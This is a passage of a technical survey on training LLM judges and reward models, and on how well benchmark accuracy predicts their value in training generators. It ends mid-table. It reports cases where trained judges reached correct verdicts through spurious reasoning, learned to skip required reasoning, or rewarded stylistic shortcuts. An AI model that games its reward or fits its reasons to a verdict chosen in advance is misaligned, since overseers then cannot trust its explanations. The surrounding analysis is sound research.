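Supervised training on correct judgements barely improved the model. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned to imitate standard phrases that appear in both correct and incorrect judgements. DPO compares two judgements of the same answers, so what they share largely cancels out and the model learns mostly from their differences.

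The reasons did make Con-J less dependent on length. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues added a redundant restatement to the preferred answer in every training pair, then tested the judges on unaltered pairs. The verdict-only version was right 83% of the time when the better answer was longer, but only 47% of the time when it wasn't. The full version was right 68% and 59% of the time, respectively. Their average accuracies were similar, so an overall score would not have shown the difference.

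Training improved the correctness of the reasons but not their consistency with the verdicts. Graduate students scored the reasons for 100 mathematics questions without knowing which model had written them. The average score for correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5 after training, while the score for consistency fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. When the reason didn't clearly support the verdict, Con-J was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 85% overall. A developer could use such mismatches to decide which verdicts a person should check.

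### Direct Judgement Preference Optimization

Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce applied the same idea to 680,000 training pairs. Their labels came from 17 human-annotated datasets and five synthetic ones, and covered ratings of single answers and yes-or-no checks as well as comparisons. They sampled 20 judgements per item from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rather than having each judge write its own examples, and sorted the judgements by whether they matched the label.

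They trained on three kinds of pair:

- **Critiques** made up 70% of the data. Each pair contrasts a written judgement that reaches the labelled verdict with one that misses it.
- **Bare verdicts** made up 15%. These are the same judgements with the reasoning removed, because in a long critique only a few tokens express the decision.
- **Deduction** made up the last 15%. The judge receives a critique and has to reconstruct the answer it describes. The real answer is the preferred output, and a weaker model's reconstruction is the rejected one.

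The training loss combined DPO with supervised learning on the preferred outputs. An 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 71.3% on the seven pairwise benchmarks before this training, 73.2% after supervised learning alone, and 80.9% after the full method. Training without the bare verdicts brought it to only 76.3%, even though the judge still wrote critiques when tested. Removing the deduction task lowered the average by only 0.6 points and made ratings of single answers slightly more accurate.

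The rejected examples also worked better when they were harder to tell from the preferred ones. In an earlier experiment, taking the rejected examples from the 70-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 78.8%. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped also rose, from 80.7% to 85.9%.

The results against scalar models are less favourable than Con-J's. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 88.7%, while Skywork-Reward, a scalar model of the same size, scored 92.5%. The 70-billion-parameter judge reached 92.7%, so the generative approach needed a much larger model to match it. However, the training data differed, so this is a weaker test of the two designs than Con-J's comparison on identical labels. The generative judge could also follow new grading criteria and explain its verdicts,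 but it took longer to produce each one.

For every pairwise benchmark except RewardBench, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each judge in both answer orders and reported the better result. This inflates the average accuracy of judges whose results depend on the order.

They also used their largest judge to improve a generator. For each prompt, the judge scored several answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they then used DPO to train the generator to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an LLM as the final grader, the trained generator beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 42.5% of the time. The published figure for the same generator trained with scores from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, was 40.5%. The larger judge may have helped, but a two-point difference between separate experiments doesn't establish how much.

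*FairJudge* (2026) uses a variant of DPO that treats a stronger judge's output as preferred and the current judge's output as rejected. The pairs don't need human labels, but the trained judge may learn the stronger judge's mistakes.

### Self-Taught Evaluators

Researchers can also build the pairs so that the better answer is known in advance. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) began with 20,582 prompts that people had written to chatbots, most of which required reasoning. A language model answered each prompt, then wrote a similar but different prompt and a good answer to that one. The second answer is well written but responds to the wrong question, so it serves as the worse answer to the original.

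The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Mixtral wrote 15 judgements for each pair in the first round, and the latest version of the judge wrote them in later rounds. The method kept one judgement that picked the intended winner and discarded the pair if none did. Supervised training on the kept judgements, restarted from the original model each round, produced the next version. A better judge got more of the hard pairs right, which gave the next version more examples to learn from.

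Over five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model trained in a similar way on about 10,000 human annotations from HelpSteer2 reached 85.6%, and a scalar model trained on those annotations reached 88.8%. The synthetic method matched human labels on this benchmark, but it used about twice as many prompts.

Agreement with people improved much less. On MT-Bench, the judge matched human choices 77.8% of the time before training and 78.9% after five rounds. Humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, so a judge could score at least that high. On HelpSteer2's human labels, accuracy rose more, from 65.5% to 71.0%.

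Most of the gain on RewardBench came from "Chat Hard", a category of difficult comparisons, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. In the easier chat category, accuracy fell by one point. This fits the way the training pairs were made. A judge trained on answers to the wrong question learns to check whether an answer does what the user asked, but not to tell which of two relevant answers people would enjoy more. Wang, Xu and colleagues raise a related concern that the examples in EvalBiasBench, a test of judge biases, closely resemble the training data of self-taught judges.

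Dropping human labels saves money and makes it easy to create new pairs when older ones no longer resemble current models' answers. But people still contribute indirectly, since they wrote the prompts and the starting model had already learned from human feedback. The synthetic labels can also be wrong, because a model asked for a worse answer may occasionally write a better one.

### Where trained judges stand now

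The claims of these 2024 methods to match or beat GPT-4o now matter mainly as history. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, from October 2025, gives a more recent comparison. In it, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, about a third of them comparisons. On JudgeBench, a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%:

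| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| FARE-8B | 55.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B, without judge training | 59.4% |
| FARE-20B, trained from gpt-oss-20B | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, without judge training | 70.3% |
| GPT-5, without judge training | 84.9% |

Specialised training added about five points to gpt-oss-20B, but moving to the 120-billion-parameter model in the same family added 11, and GPT-5 was far ahead of both. Training helped more with tool use, raising gpt-oss-20B from 61.3% to 76.7% on When2Call, slightly above GPT-5's 75.8%. GPT-5 now has several successors, so today's best general models probably have a larger lead over these judges.

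These benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can recognise correct reasoning, code or tool use. They are less useful for measuring taste. Con-J's creative writing results favoured training on local labels, with a 7-billion-parameter judge reaching 72% while GPT-4o barely beat chance. Newer general models may have narrowed that gap.

FARE also complicates the case for DPO, because Xu and colleagues used only supervised learning. That method had improved judges little in the experiments of Ye and colleagues and of Wang, Xu and colleagues. At each step of FARE's training, the current judge wrote four judgements per example. Xu and colleagues kept one correct judgement at random and reduced a fixed share of those kept to verdicts without explanations. Self-Taught Evaluators also improved through repeated supervised learning. The weak results in the other two studies may therefore reflect how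 they chose and refreshed their examples rather than a general limit of supervised learning.

### Adapting a judge cheaply

A developer who needs a judge for a specialised task can start from a trained judge. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on another 12,500 pairs about whether answers stayed faithful to supplied documents. It reached 55.6% on a benchmark for this skill, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 45.2% after training on the same pairs. The judge's broader accuracy fell only slightly. The DPO constant $\beta$ controlled the trade-off between specialised and broader accuracy, and low values made the judge more specialised.

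Prompt optimisation changes only the judge's prompt and needs far fewer labels. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) adapted Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade ChatInvent, a drug-discovery assistant used at AstraZeneca. Five experts rated 30 of ChatInvent's answers on completeness, relevance, clarity and whether it stayed within its intended role. An optimiser used 20 of the rated answers to add worked examples to the judge's prompt, leaving ten for the test.

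Agreement with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The measure gives full credit for an exact match and half credit for a score one step away. With ten answers and four ratings each, the gain amounts to a net half-point improvement on five of the 40 ratings. That is too few to tell how much the method would help on new answers.

The ten test answers weren't fully independent either. Granqvist and colleagues had chosen Gemini over three other models partly because it agreed most closely with the experts on all 30 answers, including those ten. The questions also came from 20 templates, so some of the 30 must have been variants of one another, possibly on both sides of the split.

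Soft-prompt tuning replaces hand-written wording with numbers learned in training. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Soft-prompt tuning places extra embeddings before the text and adjusts only those, not the model's weights. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used 32 of them in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*. For Llama 3.1 8B, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of eight billion, and a developer can store a separate set for each grading task.

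Janusko and colleagues used soft prompts to train judges to rate online-shop chatbots from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. This method needs little computing power but many labels. The training set contained 9,615 chatbot responses with three human ratings each, and the test set, with 1,941 responses, was also much larger than the one for ChatInvent. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure the judges' agreement with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values are systematic disagreement. Agreement was higher with soft prompts than with the short written instructions for all four models and all three qualities. For Qwen 3.5 0.8B, agreement on toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74.

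The gains were so large partly because the short instructions worked so badly. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the full guidelines that the human annotators used raised its agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training, though longer guidelines gave mixed results for bias and personalisation. Janusko and colleagues tried two ways of initialising the soft prompts and reported whichever did better on the test set, which slightly inflates the results.

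The adapted Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. But the OpenAI models received only the short instructions, and these larger models might have matched or beaten the small judge if they had been given the full guidelines or a few labelled examples.

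## Judges trained to reason before they decide

Con-J and Salesforce's judges learned through DPO from pairs of right and wrong judgements. Many newer judges learn by reinforcement learning instead, with the judge in the role that a generator usually has. It reads a prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the preference label:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

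Here $l$ is the answer that the label favours and $\hat{l}$ is the judge's choice. A short program can extract the verdict and compare the two, as it would check the answer to an arithmetic problem. The formula does not score the reasoning itself. The hope is that sound reasoning leads to the right verdict more often than bad reasoning does, so rewarding right verdicts also makes sound reasoning more common.

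### One group of verdicts

Suppose the judge compares the two replies to the professor eight times. Six judgements pick the polite reply, which the label favours, and two pick the curt one. The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives each correct judgement an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.43 \approx +0.58$ and each wrong one an advantage of $(0-0.75)/0.43 \approx -1.73$. Every token in a judgement, including its reasoning, receives that judgement's advantage.

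If a share $p$ of the group is right, the values are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right judgement and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one:

| Right verdicts out of eight | Value of each right judgement | Value of each wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. When all eight verdicts in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, the judge learns nothing because no judgement did better than the others. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided such groups in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* by keeping only comparisons that their judge got right in two to six of eight attempts.

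### J1 and the order of the answers

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges at Meta on 22,000 pairs of answers without human preference labels. For 17,000 chatbot prompts, they produced the worse answer by having a model answer an altered prompt, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they used an answer that reached the wrong result as the worse one.

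J1's main addition concerns position bias. Each training batch contains both orders of every pair, and in one version the judge earns a reward only if it is right in both. The table shows percentages for the 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers to questions with checkable solutions:

| Training | Right in the first order | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
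|---|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 58.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent but no more accurate in a single order.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that reads one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It learned from the same pairs, earning a reward when the better answer got the higher score. Its scores can't depend on the order of the answers. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied another 9.4%, which Whitehouse and colleagues count as a clear improvement on the pairwise judge's 43.9%. However, the pairwise judge has to be right in both orders to score on that measure, while the single-answer judge has to be right only once. Splitting the ties evenly gives the single-answer judge 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise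 judge's accuracy in one order, so it is more consistent but no better at judging quality.

Training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to become the larger J1 raised its score from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench, from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, and from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a judge from content. But its agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Self-Taught Evaluators, whose judge learned from similar pairs, had shown much the same pattern.

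Reinforcement learning seemed to help more than DPO. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same pairs as J1 through two rounds of DPO. On PPE, which combines the checkable questions with the human votes, J1 scored 5.7 points higher than EvalPlanner at 8 billion parameters and 1.7 points higher at 70 billion. On RewardBench, however, the larger EvalPlanner scored half a point higher.

### Criteria that the judge writes itself

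*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria before it critiques the answers. For the email to the professor, the criteria might be courtesy, honesty and a realistic new date. It then scores each answer from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise.

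An early experiment showed why it might be worth training judges to write criteria. On difficult chat comparisons, Google's Gemma-2-27B was right 59.1% of the time without criteria and 64.0% with criteria it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with criteria from GPT-4o that had already led to the right verdict. Selecting those criteria required knowing the correct verdict, so the 68.0% shows what good criteria could achieve, not what a judge can do unaided.

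Liu and colleagues also sample several judgements, each of which may use different criteria, and add up the scores for each answer. A single 1-to-10 score often produces ties, whereas a sum of 32 scores can separate answers more finely. The average over four sets of benchmark results rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 70.6 with eight, but only to 71.0 with 32. Using a second model to score the judgements and discard the weaker half raised the 32-sample result to 72.8.

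The same experiments include a scalar reward model trained from the same starting model and, as far as possible, on the same data. DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on RewardBench (86.0% against 81.7%) and much higher on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (69.0% against 57.9%). The scalar model predicted Chatbot Arena votes more accurately (68.3% against 64.7%). Even with 32 filtered judgements, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 67.2% on those votes.

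*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that first classifies each prompt as chat or reasoning. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria, and for mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before looking for mistakes in the answers. Before reinforcement learning, the judge learns to imitate about 8,700 judgements from stronger models such as OpenAI's o3.

Chen, Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

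| Version | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 85.8% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 89.5% |
| Plus self-written criteria | 90.1% |
| Plus separate procedures for chat and reasoning | 90.8% |
| Plus imitation of stronger judges first | 91.4% |

The plain verdict reward accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Imitation may still improve the criteria. In one example, about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge trained without imitation chose criteria such as relevance and range, and preferred a long list that included symptoms not typical of the disease. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, identified those errors and picked the other answer.

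Chen, Li and colleagues also tested whether training on written reasoning helped. A model trained to imitate full judgements averaged 79.2% on three benchmarks, while one trained on only the verdicts from the same 9,000 or so examples averaged 76.6%. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, RMB. Con-J had shown no such advantage from written reasons, but it was trained on reasons it had generated itself. RM-R1's reasons came from stronger models, and training on them may have transferred some of those models' knowledge.

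The best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5% on the three benchmarks, ahead of 78.8% for the best scalar model in that comparison. Scalar models have since improved. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, at 93.7% on RewardBench and 82.6% on RM-Bench. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 in the table above scored 91.4% and 79.1%, so a judge doesn't need to write out its reasoning to do well on these tests.

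### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the example of eight judgements, one of the six correct judgements might be based on the polite reply proposing a new date, and another only on its being longer. Both get +0.58, so training makes both kinds of reasoning more common. A judge can also pick a winner from superficial cues and then write reasons to fit.

A judge trained to reason may even stop reasoning altogether. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an NVIDIA judge to pick a few criteria and note possible problems, then reread the answers with those problems in mind. When they removed the penalty for omitting parts of this format, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and output only a verdict.

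When a judge is trained to assess mathematical proofs, a rising score can be misleading. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) rewarded a judge for matching human verdicts on whether proofs were correct. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with a known final answer, the same share rose only from 60% to 63%, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly learned to recognise bad style, such as missing justifications, and did not get better at mathematics. The collection that supplied the training data allows such shortcuts, since a rule that looked only for the word "triangle" and a row of dashes was right on 65% of its test proofs.

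### R-Align: checking the explanation

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measures how often judges are right for the wrong reason. It calls a judgement spuriously correct if the verdict matches the label but the reasoning misses the decisive point in a reference explanation. In the paper's example, someone describes a disastrous presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the more sympathetic answer but gives its use of bullet points as the reason.

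Qwen3-14B, a general model, and RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge, matched 74.1% and 74.7% of the labels in HelpSteer3, but 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Each model then served as the judge in a separate training run of the same generator. The reward given by the judge rose in both runs, but the generator's benchmark results kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

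Training that rewarded only correct verdicts raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts backed by faulty reasoning from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align gives a reward only when the verdict is correct and a second model accepts the reasoning. During training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B checked the reasoning against reference explanations written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With this reward, Qwen3-14B reached 76.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its correct verdicts were backed by faulty reasoning.

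Lai and colleagues then used several judges to train Qwen3-8B as a generator with PPO. The generator earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 when it did not or when the answer was too long. Other LLMs graded the results on WildBench and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of user requests, while AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with known answers:

| Judge that trained the generator | WildBench | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | Average of eight benchmarks |
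|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 26.5 | 67.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B as released | 79.4 | 46.6 | 64.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict reward | 84.3 | 53.1 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 89.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| 14B, verdict reward | 88.1 | 55.9 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 92.6 | 60.2 | 67.2 | 61.7 |

R-Align beat the verdict reward overall at both judge sizes. At 8 billion parameters, verdict training made the judge slightly less useful on average than the untrained model, mainly because the generator did worse at mathematics. But at this size, R-Align scored about three points lower than the verdict reward on tests of instruction following and multi-turn conversation.

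The comparison doesn't prove that checking the reasoning caused the gains. R-Align's judge learned from Gemini 3 Pro's explanations, which the verdict-trained judge never had, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge. For most of the training data, Gemini also saw the label before explaining it, so those explanations may be rationalisations. However, people broadly agreed with Gemini's checks in a sample of 53 judgements, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1.

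The quality of the judges' reasoning predicted the generators' results well. On HelpSteer3, the share of judgements with both a correct verdict and acceptable reasoning correlated at 0.95 with the trained generators' average results, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. Both figures come from a small set of closely related judges.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Chen, Zhao and colleagues train a judge, STEP-GRM, that writes several criteria, decides for each one whether answer A wins, answer B wins or the two tie, and then picks an overall winner. A separate model with 4 billion parameters, called a probe, checks the judge's decision on each criterion. The probe sees the prompt, the two answers and one criterion, but not the overall verdict, so the verdict can't bias its checks towards one side. The probe's weights stay fixed while the judge trains.

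Suppose the judge picks answer A overall and on all four of its criteria, but the probe scores two criteria for A, one for B, and one as a tie. If the label is A, the judge earns the full reward for its verdict but only half the reward for its criteria. An additional training signal improves the choice of criteria. Training rescores the judge's own text with a good reference list of criteria in the context, and favours the tokens that this list makes more probable.

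Results on HelpSteer3 show the problem and the effect of the remedy:

| Training | Overall verdicts right | Decisions on single criteria right |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger judge | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Plus verdict reward | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Plus supervision of the criteria | 76.7% | 65.8% |

The verdict reward made the judge more accurate overall but made its individual decisions worse, as one would expect if it was adjusting its reasons to fit the winner. Supervising the criteria improved both. However, the scores may be inflated by habits that two Qwen3.5 models share. Qwen3.5-Plus turned the human annotators' comments into reference judgements and did the scoring, while another Qwen3.5 model wrote the examples that the judge and probe learned from.

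Chen, Zhao and colleagues also used STEP-GRM to pick training pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained the model on them with DPO. Its average over three win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, both graded by LLMs, rose from 40.3% to 48.8%, compared with 47.1% when a Skywork scalar model chose the pairs. The experiment did not include a generator trained with a verdict-only version of the same judge, so it provides less evidence than R-Align's about what supervising the reasons contributes.

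### What the reasoning costs

A scalar reward model processes each answer in a single pass, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs another pass for every token, and J1's pairwise judgements are about 500 tokens long. Jiao and colleagues timed several judges on two NVIDIA H100 chips. A scalar model with 7 billion parameters took 0.015 seconds per item, while an RM-R1 of the same size took 5.1 seconds, about 340 times as long. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 took 10.3 seconds, about 40 times as long as a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. *RLBFF* (2025) puts the difference at roughly a factor of 100, in both training and use.

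A training step with 64 prompts and eight answers to each needs 512 scores. Scoring the answers one after another at the 7-billion-parameter speeds takes about eight seconds with the scalar model and 44 minutes with RM-R1. Real systems score many answers at once, which shortens both times and probably narrows the gap.

Chen, Li and colleagues propose generating the next batch of answers while the judge works on the current one. If generating and judging each take a minute, a step takes one minute instead of two. But the amount of computing stays the same, and the generator has to write each batch before it has learned from the previous one.

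The number of judgements matters as well as the cost of each one. For $n$ answers, separate scoring takes $n$ judgements and a knockout tournament takes $n-1$, but comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, and twice that to cover both orders:

| Method | Judgements for 8 answers | Judgements for 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 64 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 63 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 2,016 |
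| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 4,032 |

A knockout tournament is enough for best-of-*n*, which needs only a winner, but GRPO needs a reward for every answer. Lai and colleagues limited the number of comparisons by comparing each answer with one fixed alternative, though this yields only a win or a loss. DeepSeek-GRM can score several answers in one judgement. Scoring each answer separately is the simplest option, but J1's single-answer judges gave both answers the same score on 8% to 17% of pairs. Averaging several scores per answer reduces these ties, but each extra score requires another full judgement.

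## Why agreement with annotators does not fix a judge's value in training

A developer choosing between a fast scalar model and a slow reasoning judge would usually start with benchmark scores. Most benchmarks for judges contain a fixed set of prompts, each with answers that people, a program or another model have already sorted into better and worse. The score measures static agreement, which is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the better answer. An 8-billion-parameter judge can be scored on RewardBench 2, one of the newer benchmarks, in about eight minutes, whereas measuring how well it trains a generator takes a full training run.

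A judge used in training scores the current generator's answers, not the benchmark's, and many training methods use the size of its scores as well as their order. A benchmark therefore helps a developer choose a judge only if it predicts how good the resulting generator will be. *R-Align* gives one reason to doubt that it does, since its judges' accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the generators they trained.

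### From benchmark scores to trained generators

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick et al., 2024) was an early benchmark whose creators also looked at how judges performed in training. It takes its human votes from Chatbot Arena and its checkable questions from five existing tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) object that developers also use those five tests to measure generators. A judge's score may then seem to predict a generator's results only because both come from the same questions.

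RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed to chatbots. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Five sets of prompts test factual accuracy, following precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth set has several right answers per question. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to green. Judges score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

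RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-*n* results well. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 answers to each question in seven tests, and 113 judges each picked one answer per question. The judges' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average results of the answers they picked. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak generator because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of judge mattered less.

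Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 judges to train the same generator with PPO and measured its average score on nine benchmark tasks. It started at 54.1. The table shows eight of the judges, and the last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only from row to row:

| Judge's starting model and training data | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
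|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, two datasets | 68.5 | 61.8 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, two datasets, other settings | 68.0 | 62.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 55.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, Tulu data, longer training | 49.8 | 59.5 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, deliberately poor | 41.4 | 62.2 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu, deliberately very poor | 6.1 | 36.2 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama Instruct, two datasets | 72.6 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
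| Tulu, Skywork data only | 67.1 | 61.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

Very inaccurate judges harmed training, but above a certain level, further accuracy did not improve the generator. Nine matched judges scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, yet the generators trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.26, which is not detectably different from zero with nine judges. The method may explain part of this levelling off, because Malik and colleagues reported the best version of each generator from several settings and stages of training. This hides whether a judge works well only briefly or needs careful tuning.

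Training the generator with DPO on the same preference data, without a separate judge, gave 60.3. This suggests that the data or the generator was now limiting the results, and that a more accurate judge could add little.

The Llama-based judge had the highest benchmark score of all 17 and was the best at picking from 16 answers, yet training with it barely changed the generator's performance. Two similar judges did only slightly better. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the mismatch between them arose only in the later stages of training. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. A mismatch in prompts also hurt, though less. Judges trained only on the Skywork collection, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, brought the generator to 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's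 training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the judge.

PPE did no better at identifying judges that train good generators. One deliberately poor judge predicted 62.2% of the human votes, slightly more than the judge in the table's first row (61.8%), but the generator it trained finished more than three points lower. Across all 17 judges, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's human votes and 0.95 with accuracy on its correctness questions, so the benchmarks largely measure the same thing, although the deliberately poor judges inflate these correlations.

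### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while reinforcement learning often also uses how much higher it is. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a good training judge must also spread its scores over the answers the generator actually gives. They call this spread reward variance:

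$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\,\big)^2, \qquad \bar r = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Each answer counts in proportion to its probability, so a large score difference between answers that the generator never writes adds nothing.

Suppose the student's email has only three possible replies. The generator writes a curt one with probability 0.4, a rambling one with probability 0.4 and a polite one with probability 0.2. The polite reply is the best and the curt one the worst.

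| | Curt | Rambling | Polite | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00006 |
| Judge B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.15 |

Judge B wrongly prefers the curt reply to the rambling one, so a benchmark would favour judge A. But judge B teaches much faster. In the simplest kind of generator, which has one adjustable number per answer, each training step changes that number in proportion to

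$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\,\big)$$

This is $0.2 \times (0.52 - 0.508) = 0.0024$ for the polite reply under judge A and $0.2 \times (1 - 0.24) = 0.152$ under judge B, about 63 times as much. With a step size of 1 and no KL penalty, one step raises the probability of the polite reply from 20% to 20.06% under judge A and to 23.9% under judge B. Judge B's mistake does little harm here, because both poor replies become less likely relative to the polite one.

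With a KL penalty, a narrow range of scores limits the final result as well as the speed of training. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the generator that maximizes the score minus the penalty gives the polite reply 25% of the time under judge A, however long training lasts, and almost 100% of the time under judge B.

In best-of-*n* sampling, the two judges would be almost equally good, since both choose a polite reply whenever one is available. Judge B's mistake matters only when none of the *n* replies is polite, which happens about 3% of the time with 16 replies. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-*n*. This helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-*n* results much better than PPO results.

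Their main theorem covers ordinary language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The theorem holds whether the reward is the judge's own score or the true quality of the answers. When variance is low, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly either, so training stays in a flat region for a long time. High variance, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee fast progress or progress in the right direction.

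A judge can also suit one generator but not another. Suppose a weaker generator writes the polite reply once in 10,000 attempts and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Judge B's variance falls from 0.15 to about 0.003, and nearly all of what remains comes from its mistaken preference for the curt reply, so early training would mostly reinforce that mistake. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that training with an almost completely inaccurate judge can improve a generator faster than training with a perfect one. Both proofs assume the simple generator with one adjustable number per answer, and all the theorems assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates from samples.

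### Testing the theory on trained generators

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several judges. ArmoRM served as the reference judge. Five judges learned from its preferences, with different shares of their training pairs coming from the generator's own answers and the rest from UltraFeedback. For a sixth, they took ArmoRM and shrank its scores by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking intact. The table shows three of the learned judges and both versions of ArmoRM:

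| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
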